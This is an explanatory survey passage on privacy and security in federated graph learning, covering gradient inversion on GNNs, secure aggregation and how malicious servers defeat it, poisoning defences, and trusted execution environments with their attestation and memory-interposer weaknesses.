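An older approach starts with a random graph and adjusts it until the gradient it would produce matches the one the server received. The same method works well for images because pixel values can change in small steps. A link either exists or does not, so the attacker has to treat links as numbers between 0 and 1 and round them at the end.

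Sinha and colleagues tried this on networks of Facebook pages and GitHub developers. When the server received a separate gradient for every node, the attack on GraphSAGE recovered the nodes' features with an average error of 0.2% or less and found nearly all the links. With only one gradient for the whole graph, which is more realistic, the feature error rose to about 60%, but at least 97% of the links the attack predicted were real. The attack works better on graphs in which linked nodes have similar features, as they often do in social networks.

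*FedGIG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the bonds in molecules. Its attack gradually reduces the number of bonds allowed per atom, then uses a network trained on other molecules from the same dataset to fill in common patterns such as rings. It reports an accuracy of 89% to 94%, but most pairs of atoms have no bond, so predicting no bonds at all for a molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds would be 89% accurate. A more useful measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of correctly predicted bonds divided by the number of bonds in either the real or the predicted molecule. It was only 0.43 to 0.56. At 0.45, an attacker who predicted 20 bonds for the 20-atom molecule would get about 12 right.

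In *GraphDLG*, Wei, Gong and colleagues (2026) combined guessing with exact calculation. The server divides the gradients of the final classifier to get a vector that summarises the whole graph. A network trained on other graphs, even random ones, predicts the links from this vector. The server can then calculate the node features by solving equations layer by layer, without a list of possible values. Wei and colleagues report that this beat earlier methods by more than 25% at recovering links and more than 5% at recovering features. But the feature calculation depends on the predicted links, so errors in the links lead to errors in the features.

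### Inferring only the mix of labels

A server can learn something useful without reconstructing any record, such as the share of a bank's accounts that are fraudulent or the share of a hospital's patients who have a particular disease. Either figure may be a trade secret.

For each class, the gradient of the last layer's bias is the average of $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y$ is 1 for nodes in the class and 0 for other nodes. If an untrained model gives every account a 50% chance of being fraudulent and the gradient is 0.3, the share of fraudulent accounts is 0.5 − 0.3, or 20%. The weights' gradients contain the same difference, but multiplied by each node's embedding, which varies from node to node.

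Cheng and colleagues remove most of this variation by having the server shrink the model's weights before sending them out. All nodes then have nearly the same embedding, so the server can calculate the mix of labels. It restores the old weights afterwards, so the attack uses up one round of training. On six graphs, the inferred mix had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. But the server has to be malicious, and participants could notice the sudden drop in the weights.

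The same paper reports perfect results for inferring how dense a graph is when the GNN predicts links. This is weak evidence because the tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so guessing an even split every time would also have been perfect.

*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that an honest-but-curious server can use. The server simulates federated training on similar data of its own, records how the last layer changes for different mixes of labels, and trains a network to infer the mix from those changes. When labels were divided randomly among participants, the similarity between the inferred and true mixes was 0.97 to 0.99 on four graphs, against 0.49 to 0.92 for random guesses. When one class dominated each participant's data on Cora, the similarity was 0.70, which was worse than guessing. The method also works less well if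 the server has no real data for the simulation. With synthetic data, the similarity in the random case on Cora fell from 0.97 to 0.88, about the same as for guessing, though the method still beat guessing on the paper's two other measures.

### Batches, local steps, noise and sums

Larger batches make reconstruction harder because the server has to separate more records. Sinha and colleagues tested this with GraphSAGE. On GitHub, the average error in a node's features was 28% with batches of 5 nodes and 132% with batches of 50, which is worse than guessing all zeros. On synthetic graphs, the error was only 4% with batches of 50. Their conclusion that an attacker can recover batches of 50 "with high accuracy" therefore depends heavily on the data. Their attack also used no techniques designed for batches. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026)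 notes that newer attacks on other kinds of data can handle large batches or combine leaks from several rounds.

Research on images gives some reason to doubt attacks that work by guessing and adjusting. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) found that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images this way from modern, well-tuned models, even when the batch is a single image. This finding affects GRAIN less because GRAIN tests lists of discrete values.

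Several local training steps, as in federated averaging, also blur the gradient. GRAIN's first test might still work. If a participant takes plain gradient steps on the same graph, each step adds another weighted sum of the same features, so the total still shows which features are possible. The later tests would become inexact, because the inputs to later layers change with the weights. Drencheva and colleagues leave federated averaging and all defences to future work. Cheng and colleagues' attack on label mixes remained almost perfect after five passes through the local data.

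Noise would disrupt GRAIN's tests because a noisy gradient no longer fits the real records exactly, but the only graph experiments with noise covered here test attacks that recover the mix of labels. Cheng and colleagues found that adding noise to the gradients for node-level differential privacy barely affected their attack, because the attack sums many entries and the noise largely cancels out. Adding noise to the labels worked better, because the server then recovered the mix of noisy labels. But a server that knows how the noise works may be able to correct for it, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. Nakarmi and colleagues found that gradient noise stopped their attack only at levels that ruined the GNN's accuracy, which fell on Cora from 70% with the least noise to 47% with the most.

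Summing the participants' updates before the server sees them has a similar effect to using a larger batch. If 15 companies each train on a molecule with 20 atoms, the sum covers 300 atoms, which could fill all 300 dimensions and make GRAIN's test useless. In all the graph attacks described here, the attacker is assumed to see each participant's update separately, so the results don't measure how much a sum would leak. Secure aggregation can hide the individual updates from an honest server, but a dishonest one may be able to bypass it.

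## Secure aggregation: hiding single updates, and what a dishonest server can still learn

GRAIN and similar attacks start from one participant's update, but federated averaging needs only the sum of all the updates. Secure aggregation gives the server that sum without revealing the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) developed such a protocol for phones step by step, and *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), by the same group, gave the full version with security proofs. Secure aggregation works well against a server that only looks at what it receives, but a server that also chooses what to send is much harder to stop.

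### Masks that cancel

Suppose three banks, A, B and C, train a model with a single weight and want to return updates of 0.8, 1.4 and 0.5. They write these as 8, 14 and 5 and keep only remainders after division by 100. Each pair of banks agrees on a random number, called a mask: 31 for A and B, 58 for A and C, and 76 for B and C. In each pair, the bank that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

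| Bank | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | + 31 + 58 | 97 |
| B | 14 | − 31 + 76 | 59 |
| C | 5 | − 58 − 76 | 71 |

The server adds the last column and gets 227, which leaves 27, the sum of the three updates. Dividing by three gives a new weight of 0.9. Any other updates that add up to 27, such as 20, 3 and 4, would have produced the same three messages with the same probability, so the server learns only the sum.

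A real update may have millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. To avoid sending each other such long masks, the banks use Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Each bank publishes a public key and keeps a private one. When A combines its private key with B's public key, it gets the same secret number that B gets from its own private key and A's public key. Both banks then seed a pseudorandom generator with this number to produce a mask of any length.

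### When a participant drops out

Suppose C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection. The server adds 97 and 59 and gets 56 instead of 22, because the masks 58 and 76 no longer cancel. It could ask A and B for those masks, but A or B might also drop out before answering.

Each bank therefore prepares for dropouts by splitting its private key into pieces with Shamir's secret sharing, which can recover the key even if some pieces are lost. Suppose C's key is 40. C picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line $40 + 7x$. It gives A the line's height at $x = 1$, which is 47, and B the height at $x = 2$, which is 54. Together, A and B can reconstruct the line and read off 40 at $x = 0$. Either bank alone has only one point, and many lines pass through it. Real versions use remainders after division by a large prime, so that one point reveals nothing about the key, and use curves when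 reconstruction should take more than two pieces. Once C has dropped out, A and B send their pieces to the server, which rebuilds the key, recomputes 58 and 76, and corrects 56 to 22.

This recovery would expose C's update if C was only slow and its message of 71 arrived after the server had rebuilt C's masks. The server could then calculate 71 + 58 + 76 = 205, which leaves 5, C's update. A malicious server could get the same result by pretending that C had dropped out.

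Each bank therefore adds a second mask, which it shares with nobody, and distributes pieces of that one as well. If C's private mask is 20, it sends 91 instead of 71. The other banks give the server pieces of C's key if C has dropped out, or pieces of C's private mask if it has not, and never both. If the 91 arrives late, the server can remove the shared masks and get 25, but it does not know the 20. Participant $u$ with update $x_u$ thus sends

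$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} G(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} G(s_{u,v}) \pmod R,$$

where $G$ is the pseudorandom generator, $b_u$ is the private seed, $s_{u,v}$ is the seed that $u$ shares with $v$, and $R$ takes the place of 100.

The masks add little traffic. With 1,024 participants and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, each participant sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its update unmasked. Dropouts add more work, because the server has to recompute every mask that a missing participant shared with a remaining one. In the 2017 tests with 500 participants and 100,000 entries, the server computed for 2 seconds when nobody dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did. This overhead would be minor for a few banks. For very large groups, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes a protocol in which each participant's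 work grows far more slowly than the number of participants.

### What the protocol guarantees

Let $t$ be the number of pieces needed to rebuild a secret. If everyone follows the protocol, the server and any group of fewer than $t$ participants can pool everything they have received and still learn only the sum of the other participants' updates.

A malicious server can lie about who has dropped out. It might tell some participants that C has gone and others that C is still there, to collect both kinds of pieces. To prevent this, participants sign a list of survivors and release pieces only if at least $t$ of them have signed the same list. Two conflicting lists would need $2t$ signatures. Each honest participant signs only one list, but the $c$ participants who collude with the server can sign both, so the server can collect at most $n + c$ signatures from $n$ participants. The attack therefore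 fails as long as $2t > n + c$.

| Who may break the rules | Lowest safe $t$ | With 30 participants | Honest updates in any sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, but not the server | 1 | 1 | Not applicable, as participants do not receive the sum |
| The server alone | Just over half | 16 | At least 16 |
| The server and up to 9 participants | Just over two thirds | 21 | At least 12 |

These guarantees cover only privacy. A malicious participant can still stop the server from getting any result by sending false pieces, or distort the sum by submitting a false update.

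The server might also invent participants. It passes on everyone's public keys, so it could group one real bank with 29 fake ones, collect all the pieces of that bank's secrets, and recover its update. Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 protocol therefore relies on a public key infrastructure, a register that ties each participant's identity to a signing key the others can check. The 2016 version had no such register because phones usually cannot authenticate each other. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted the risk, arguing that the code for exchanging keys is small enough for outsiders to audit. Banks, unlike phones, could exchange keys when they sign a contract.

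A register cannot show that its members are independent of each other or of the server. Recent protocols therefore set a limit on how many participants may collude. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a scheme in which up to $T$ colluding participants learn nothing about anyone else's mask, however much computing power they have. The server can still finish the aggregation if at least $T + 1$ participants stay to the end. Someone who enrolled more than $T$ fake phones would exceed the collusion limit.

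### Two banks

The protocol hides everything except the sum and what can be worked out from it, which in a small group is a lot. If only banks A and B take part, the server publishes a new weight of 1.1, the average of theirs. Bank A can double this to 2.2 and subtract its own 0.8 to get bank B's 1.4. Secure aggregation then protects the two banks only from the server, and only while neither bank tells the server its own update. In a group of three, any two banks can pool their updates to work out the third's.

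Larger groups don't protect every entry equally. Suppose several drug companies train on molecules, and only one works with compounds that contain selenium. If the model has a weight for selenium atoms that only those compounds affect, the sum for that weight is just that company's gradient. The server might not know which company the gradient came from, but competitors might guess.

### Different weights for different participants

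A malicious server can recover a single update however many participants there are. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how to do this without breaking any part of the protocol. The security proofs assume that nobody can tamper with an honest participant's input. But in federated learning the participant computes that input, an update, from weights the server sends, so the server can influence what goes into the sum by choosing the weights.

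Their first attack makes every update except the target's useless.

1. The server sends the target the real weights and sends everyone else "dead" weights. Many networks use a nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero. If the weights of a layer are zero and its constants are negative, its output is zero for every input, and a small change in the weights does not alter that.
2. The other participants train as usual, but their gradients are zero.
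3. Everyone runs secure aggregation correctly. The sum of many zeros and one real gradient is the real gradient.
4. The server applies a gradient inversion attack to it.

With federated averaging, participants that receive dead weights return them unchanged, so the server can subtract them from the sum. If it sent banks B and C a dead weight of 0, the sum would be bank A's 0.8. One round is enough to reveal one target's update. An earlier attack described by Pasquini and colleagues compared sums over many rounds. If the updates from A, B and C add up to 27 in one round, and those from A and B add up to 22 in the next, then C's update is 5. This works only if the server sends the same weights each time, participants reuse the same data, and the server knows who took part.

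The other participants could notice that their gradients are all zero, though the target would see nothing unusual. A second attack is harder to detect. The server trains a detector into the target's model that reacts only to a particular record, and suppresses the other participants' gradients for the detector's weights, which can be as few as two. If the sum for those weights is not zero, the target has probably trained on that record. In tests on three image datasets, the attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images and never missed a record that was present. Pasquini and colleagues did not test graphs, but many GNNs use the same nonlinearity. A server might use such a detector to check whether a particular person is a customer of a particular bank.

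Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation adds no security to federated learning against a malicious server and gives a "false sense of security". This is true of the server they describe if participants do not check the weights they receive. But the protocol is still useful when the operator sends everyone the correct weights, because the operator then cannot read individual updates, and neither can a thief or a court that later obtains its records.

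### Checking that everyone has the same model

The obvious remedy is for participants to compare the weights they received. Each one signs a short fingerprint of its weights and sends it to the others through the server, and they all stop if any two fingerprints differ. This requires an extra round of messages and a register of keys to stop the server from forging signatures.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a version without the extra round, in which each pair of participants derives its mask from both the shared seed and the weights. If A and B have the same weights, both get 31, and the masks cancel. If B has different weights, it might get 67. The sum would be wrong by an amount the server cannot predict, and the attack would produce only noise.

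Neither method helps if the server sends the same malicious weights to everyone. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that several attacks do this. They add that comparison is impossible when participants are meant to have different models, as in personalised training, or when they train at different times.

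Graph systems have a similar gap. In CE-FedGNN, the server sends all banks the same weights but gives each bank different vectors for its customers' outside neighbours. These vectors also affect the bank's update, so a malicious server could alter them and the banks would not detect it by comparing weights. Bank B could prevent this by signing b1's vector before the server passes it on.

### A minimum number of contributors for each entry

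Suimon and colleagues' protocol reveals an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ participants contributed a non-zero value to it. It would hide the selenium weight if only one company had a gradient for it, and it would also hide an entry that a malicious server had suppressed for everyone but the target.

The protocol uses a small group of helpers drawn at random from the users. Each participant shares an extra mask with the helpers and adds it only to the non-zero entries of its update. The server tells the helpers who contributed to each entry, and they return the total extra mask for every entry with enough contributors. If only A contributed to an entry but the server claims that B and C did too, the helpers return the total of three masks. The summed entry contains only A's extra mask, so subtracting that total leaves the server with a random number instead of A's value.

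A server might get around the threshold by making the other contributions tiny instead of zero. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a similar approach for their own attack, where the server sends untrained weights to the target and well-trained weights to the other participants, whose gradients will then be small. The entry would have enough contributors, but nearly all its value would come from the target.

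The protocol also reveals to the server and the helpers which entries each participant changed. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk and reduce it by protecting only certain layers, which make up 5% to 40% of an update. In a film recommender, however, the changed entries would reveal which films each participant rated, which is the information FedPerGNN's decoys are meant to hide.

### Spreading the sum over several servers

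Another way to keep updates from a server is to divide them among several. Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, describe a system called DDP-SA, in which participants add noise to their gradients and then secret-share them among intermediate servers. Leaving out the noise, the three banks' updates might look like this:

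| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 17 | 46 | 45 | 8 |
| Bank B | 60 | 71 | 83 | 14 |
| Bank C | 9 | 30 | 66 | 5 |
| Sum | 86 | 47 | 94 | 27 |

Each intermediate server adds up its column and sends the result to a final server, which adds the three results. The banks don't need shared masks, so there is nothing to repair if a bank drops out. But every intermediate server has to stay online, because the final sum needs all the columns. The scheme also needs several operators, at least one of which will refuse to collude, just as FedPerGNN needs its two servers not to collude.

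If all the intermediate servers colluded, they would see each bank's gradient with noise. DDP-SA reports much higher accuracy than with local noise alone. Secret sharing does not change the noise in the sum, so the gain presumably comes from each participant adding less noise, which would leave it less protected if the servers colluded. The attack of sending different weights to different participants would also still work, because it needs only the sum. The server would recover the target's gradient with the target's own noise in it.

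### Encrypted sums of neighbour features

Secure aggregation hides the updates, but a GNN on a divided graph also needs data from neighbours at other banks. Some of this data is a sum too. The system described in *FedGCN* exchanges these sums once, before training starts. This is possible because the first layer of a simple GNN multiplies the sum of the neighbours' features by the weights:

$$\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u W = \Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\Big) W.$$

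The sum in brackets stays the same while the weights change throughout training, so a bank that has the sum can repeat the multiplication as often as it likes.

For two layers, a bank needs this sum for each of its own accounts and for each of their neighbours. In the chain of four accounts with features 1, 3, 5 and 7, bank A receives 6 for a2 and 10 for b1. From the 10, it can compute b1's first-layer value, 5, and then a2's correct second-layer value, 4, without contacting bank B again. According to *FedGCN*, training converged 51.7% faster on average than with earlier methods and needed at least 100 times less communication. With more layers, the sums may cover almost the entire graph.

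Homomorphic encryption hides the sums from the server. For b1, the server adds an encrypted 3 from bank A to an encrypted 7 from bank B, and bank A decrypts the result. All participants share one pair of keys, so if any of them gave the server the private key, the server could decrypt everyone's contributions. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, one colluding participant reveals far less, because no participant has the others' secrets.

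The problem of the known neighbour remains, and the second layer extends it to accounts two steps away. Bank A can subtract a2's value of 3 from the sum of 10 to get 7, the value of b2, an account that has never dealt with bank A. *FedGCN* acknowledges that a sum gives little privacy when a node has only one neighbour at another participant, and suggests adding noise.

Yao and colleagues measured the cost of encryption in their FedGraph library. They trained FedGCN on the Cora citation graph.

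| | Unprotected | Encrypted | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic before training | 57 MB | 1,209 MB | 58 MB |
| Time before training | 4.9 s | 17.5 s | 5.6 s |
| Total time | 12.1 s | 40.9 s | 13.1 s |
| Accuracy | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.792 |

Encryption increased the traffic before training 21-fold and more than tripled the total time, with almost no loss of accuracy. Noise seems to add far less overhead, but the comparison includes no $\varepsilon$, so we can't tell from it how much privacy the noise provided.

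Yao and colleagues reduced the traffic by compressing the features before encrypting them. The server creates a random matrix $P$, and every participant multiplies its features by it, which can turn the 1,433 numbers for each paper into 100. The sum of the compressed features equals the compressed sum, so the server can add them as before. This reduced the traffic before training by up to 93%, and accuracy remained stable. It did not reduce the traffic for encrypted weights during training. The compression does not reliably protect privacy, because Bank A could still subtract its own compressed features from a sum and get a compressed version of its neighbour's.

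Exchanging sums once works only if the sums stay the same. In a graph attention network, the sums change during training because the neighbours' weights change. In a payment graph, new payments would also change the sums, so the banks would have to repeat the exchange.

Other designs need each node's embedding separately. In CE-FedGNN, a single bank computes each account's vector, so secure aggregation cannot hide it in a sum with other banks' vectors.

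### Updates that nobody can inspect

Secure aggregation hides malicious updates from the server along with honest ones. Suppose bank C wants to raise the shared weight, which is the average of three banks' updates, to 3.0. The honest banks return 0.8 and 1.4, so C submits 6.8 to bring the sum to 9.0. In ordinary federated averaging, the server could detect that 6.8 is far from the other two values, but with secure aggregation it receives only the sum. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that an attacker can submit any weights, and that the server often has no data of its own to test the result on.

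Bonawitz and colleagues expected that a server could recognise an obviously wrong sum and repeat the round with other participants, but that subtler changes, such as doubling an update, might go unnoticed. Participants could prove, without revealing their updates, that the updates lie within an agreed range. In 2017, one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol. A range check would also not stop an attacker from sending a harmful update of normal size.

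A backdoor is an attack of this kind, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. In a payment graph, the trigger might be a few small payments between particular kinds of accounts. A laundering ring that controlled one participant could train the model to classify any account with this pattern as safe.

*Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning* (Wan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows what a server can do when allowed to inspect participants separately. Its defence, FedTGE, gives every node an energy, a number that is low if the node looks typical of the real data.

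1. After its usual training, each participant makes altered copies of its nodes, with changed features and links. It trains its model to give the real nodes low energy and the altered ones high energy.
2. It sends the server its model and the energies of its nodes.
3. The server groups participants with similar energies and excludes the group whose energies are unusually high.
4. It links the remaining participants that resemble each other, and gives those with few links less weight in the average.

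Wan and colleagues report that FedTGE outperformed existing defences on five datasets, whether the share of malicious participants was small or large. It needs no clean test data, which banks and hospitals may be unable to provide. Screening for malicious participants is difficult on graphs because triggers vary in shape and position, and honest participants' graphs differ too. A server that rejected outliers might exclude an honest bank with unusual customers.

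Participants in FedTGE compute the energies themselves, so a malicious participant could send invented values, and the server could not check them without access to the nodes. FedTGE also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server needs one number for every node and a separate model from every participant, which is the same information that attacks on updates use. The server could screen the energies first and then run secure aggregation among the participants it accepted, but a participant could send harmless energies and then submit a poisoned update.

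*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that most earlier surveys covered either privacy or security, but not both, which makes it easy to overlook the conflict between hiding updates and checking them for poisoning. One compromise is to run secure aggregation in small groups and inspect each group's sum. Smaller groups make a poisoned update easier to notice but hide honest updates less well. Another compromise is to let a program inspect individual updates inside secure hardware, where the server's operator cannot see them.

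## Secure hardware in the place of a trusted operator

A program inside secure hardware can screen updates for poisoning, sum them and add noise, all on ordinary numbers. This hardware is called a trusted execution environment, and the protected area where the program runs is an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system. Chen and colleagues suggested running VFGNN's server in a trusted execution environment as an alternative to having a government run it.

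Even with an enclave, the operator owns the machine and its network connection. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) therefore combines an enclave with audits by the participants.

### Attestation

Before sending an update, a participant needs evidence that the update will reach the agreed program in a genuine enclave. A process called attestation provides this evidence. On Intel processors, it works roughly as follows.

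1. The processor computes a hash of the program it loads into the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and a random number. It puts the public key, the random number and a hash of its inputs into a report, together with the program's hash.
3. A separate enclave supplied by Intel signs the report with an attestation key. Another Intel enclave holds a key that certifies the attestation key, and Intel vouches for the certifying key.
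4. The participant follows the signatures back to Intel. It checks that the program's hash matches the published version and that the machine has current security updates.
5. If everything matches, the participant encrypts its update so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Someone still has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same hash.

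### What the operator can still do

*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that remain even when the enclave works perfectly. The operator can block messages to or from the enclave, and it can restart the enclave from an old state. Enclaves lose their memory in a crash, so they save encrypted copies of their state outside. The operator cannot read these copies, but it can choose which one to load.

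Together, these powers let the operator learn a single bank's update. The operator lets the enclave average the updates of banks A, B and C, restarts it from its state before the calculation, and blocks bank C's message the second time. Comparing the two averages gives C's update, as in the earlier attack that compared sums over several rounds. Here the enclave reuses the same messages from A and B, so their updates cannot have changed between runs. A rule requiring at least two participants would not prevent this, since both runs satisfy it.

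Blocking messages can also distort the model. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, an operator excluded 25 of the 100 participants, each of the 25 holding pictures of trucks, and the model became poor at recognising trucks. The operator of a fraud-detection model could similarly exclude the banks that see a particular kind of fraud. Wu and colleagues examined five earlier enclave-based systems and judged all of them vulnerable to biased selection and four to replayed aggregation.

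Noise does not solve the replay problem if the enclave reuses it. Takagi and Hasegawa train with DP-FTRL, in which the noise in one round partly cancels the noise in earlier rounds. This reduces the total noise, but the enclave has to keep a record of the noise it has used and who has taken part. Suppose bank A's update is 8 and the noise for this round is −2, so the enclave releases 6. The operator starts a second copy from the same saved state and gives it only fake participants, who all send 0. The second copy releases −2, and subtracting this from 6 gives bank A's update, 8.

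Refusing to save any state would not help either. The operator could pretend there had been a crash and secretly continue with fake participants, and honest participants could not tell this from a real crash.

### Participants as auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa's answer is to make some participants confirm, in every round, that the enclave has loaded the latest state.

1. At the start, all participants agree on the list of members. The enclave creates the random seed for the noise and an identity number for the training run, which every participant stores. It also names the first auditors.
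2. For each round, the operator starts a copy of the enclave and gives it the proposed participants and a record of all previous rounds. Each entry in the record includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.
3. The enclave produces signed evidence that includes a hash of the record. The auditors check the attestation and the identity number. They sign only if they have never signed for the same record before.
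4. Once enough auditors have signed, the enclave draws the next auditors at random and adds an entry to the record.
5. The round's participants check the enclave's new evidence and send their encrypted updates. The enclave releases only the sum with noise.

If the operator loads an old state, the honest auditors recognise a record they have already signed and reject it. The operator can stop a round by blocking messages, but this does not give it an extra result to compare. It can also still propose one real phone and many fake ones as participants, but the real phone keeps its differential privacy guarantee because the enclave adds the noise itself. The enclave also rejects any participant whose participation would break an agreed limit.

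Fake participants might also become auditors and sign twice. The counting is the same as for conflicting survivor lists in secure aggregation. If 87 of 129 auditors must sign, running one round twice takes 174 signatures, so at least 45 auditors would have to sign both times. If 10% of participants are corrupt, a random draw of 129 auditors contains about 13 corrupt ones.

Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough when 10% of participants are corrupt and 10% drop out. With 10 million participants and 10,000 rounds, the chance that privacy ever fails is at most one in 100 million, and so is the chance that missing auditors halt the training. Each auditor receives 5,038 bytes and returns 64. The training run would need 1.29 million audits, or about one for every eight participants. The evaluation covers these probabilities, the message sizes and the amount of code,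 but does not include training a model.

The weakest assumption is that fewer than 10% of participants are corrupt. The design relies on a public register to certify this, although only the attacker can tell which participants are corrupt. If an operator registered enough fake accounts to make up 40% of the list, a typical draw would contain about 52 corrupt auditors, more than the 45 needed in the example. Availability also matters, because if only half the participants are online but all the corrupt ones are, a corrupt share of 10% becomes 20% among the candidates.

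Thirty banks with known identities could all audit every round. Takagi and Hasegawa reject this approach only because it would take too many resources with millions of phones.

Wu and colleagues' own system, DIST-FL, uses several servers with enclaves instead of auditors. The servers keep a shared ledger of results to prevent replays. The server leading a round must also collect reports from a majority of the servers saying which participants' updates have arrived, so it cannot falsely claim that bank C sent nothing. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 50 cloud machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 participants. But a majority of the servers must be honest, so the banks would again need several independent operators.

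Neither design was built for graphs. An enclave could aggregate neighbours' vectors across banks and return only the final predictions, but its memory accesses might reveal edges. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access to the machine can observe which memory addresses an enclave uses, because the addresses are not encrypted. If the enclave reads b1's vector each time it updates a2, the observer can infer that the two accounts are linked. To prevent this, the program would have to access memory in a pattern that does not depend on the graph, which takes extra work.

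### New words on Android keyboards

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses enclaves to learn which new words people type on its Gboard keyboard. The system counts words and does not train a GNN, but it has the same problem that users cannot inspect the server.

A phone stores words that are missing from its dictionary, encrypts them and uploads them with a list of permitted processing steps. A program called the ledger holds the decryption keys and releases them only to enclaves running the permitted steps. Those steps limit how many words each phone can contribute, add up the counts, add noise and discard rare words. Google's analysts receive only the resulting list. The ledger also runs in enclaves, and several copies of it keep a shared record, which guards against crashes and stops anyone from running the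 same analysis again to average out the noise.

The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Its privacy budget is $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ (about 1.1) per phone per week. Google's previous method added noise on each phone, with $\varepsilon = 10$ per phone per day. It took weeks and often failed for languages with few users. However, its privacy guarantee held even if Google looked at what each phone sent, whereas the new system's guarantee holds only if the enclaves and their programs work correctly.

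Outsiders can read the source code of the ledger and the processing steps. Google also publishes signatures of the programs in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can secretly change past entries. A phone uploads data only if the log contains the ledger's attestation evidence and the list of permitted steps. Researchers can therefore see which programs can receive the data, and a secret program would fail the phone's check. They cannot inspect the physical machines this way. Google's claim of full inspectability covers only server software, and the phone's check is part of a system that Google supplies.

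Google has since added another layer of protection. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that researchers will probably keep finding new ways to extract data from enclaves. In their design, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server adds the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones help decrypt only the total, with noise added. The enclave shows that the server runs the published protocol, but individual data stay encrypted even inside it. Android's SafetyCore service, which supports features such as warnings about unwanted content, will use the system to measure how well its tools work.

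### Reading encrypted memory

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can cheaply defeat its memory protection by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one such attack, Battering RAM (KU Leuven), and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed another, WireTap (SecurityWeek). Members of the WireTap group then extended their attack to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

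| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from a program under AMD's protection |

Battering RAM redirects memory addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replace them with an older copy, according to The Hacker News (2025). The other two attacks only observe the traffic. They exploit the fact that the same data at a given memory address always produce the same ciphertext, which is the same weakness that the lookup table for FedPerGNN's film numbers exploits. The attackers record the ciphertexts of known values and recognise those values when the enclave uses them in a secret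 calculation. WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing the contents of one enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and could then sign false reports for programs running without any protection. An operator with such a key could run an ordinary program that copies every update and present it as the published program. Takagi and Hasegawa's auditors would approve it because their checks depend on the same signatures. Takagi and Hasegawa recommend frequent security updates to guard against leaked keys, but these would not have stopped TEE.fail.

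Both chip makers replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. Intel (2026) lists protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as partial and protection against physical replay as absent. Programs can mix fresh random data into what they store, but this takes more memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not correct the encryption in existing processors.

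Some newer attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious software on the host could forge attestation reports and read and change memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology that Google's keyboard system uses. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time. In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, a hardware attack on Intel and AMD servers that silently discards data on its way to memory. The Hacker News (2026) also reports two other attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall. AMD issued fixes for both in August, but planned to give server makers the firmware only in November and December.

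### The chip maker, the host and the code reviewer

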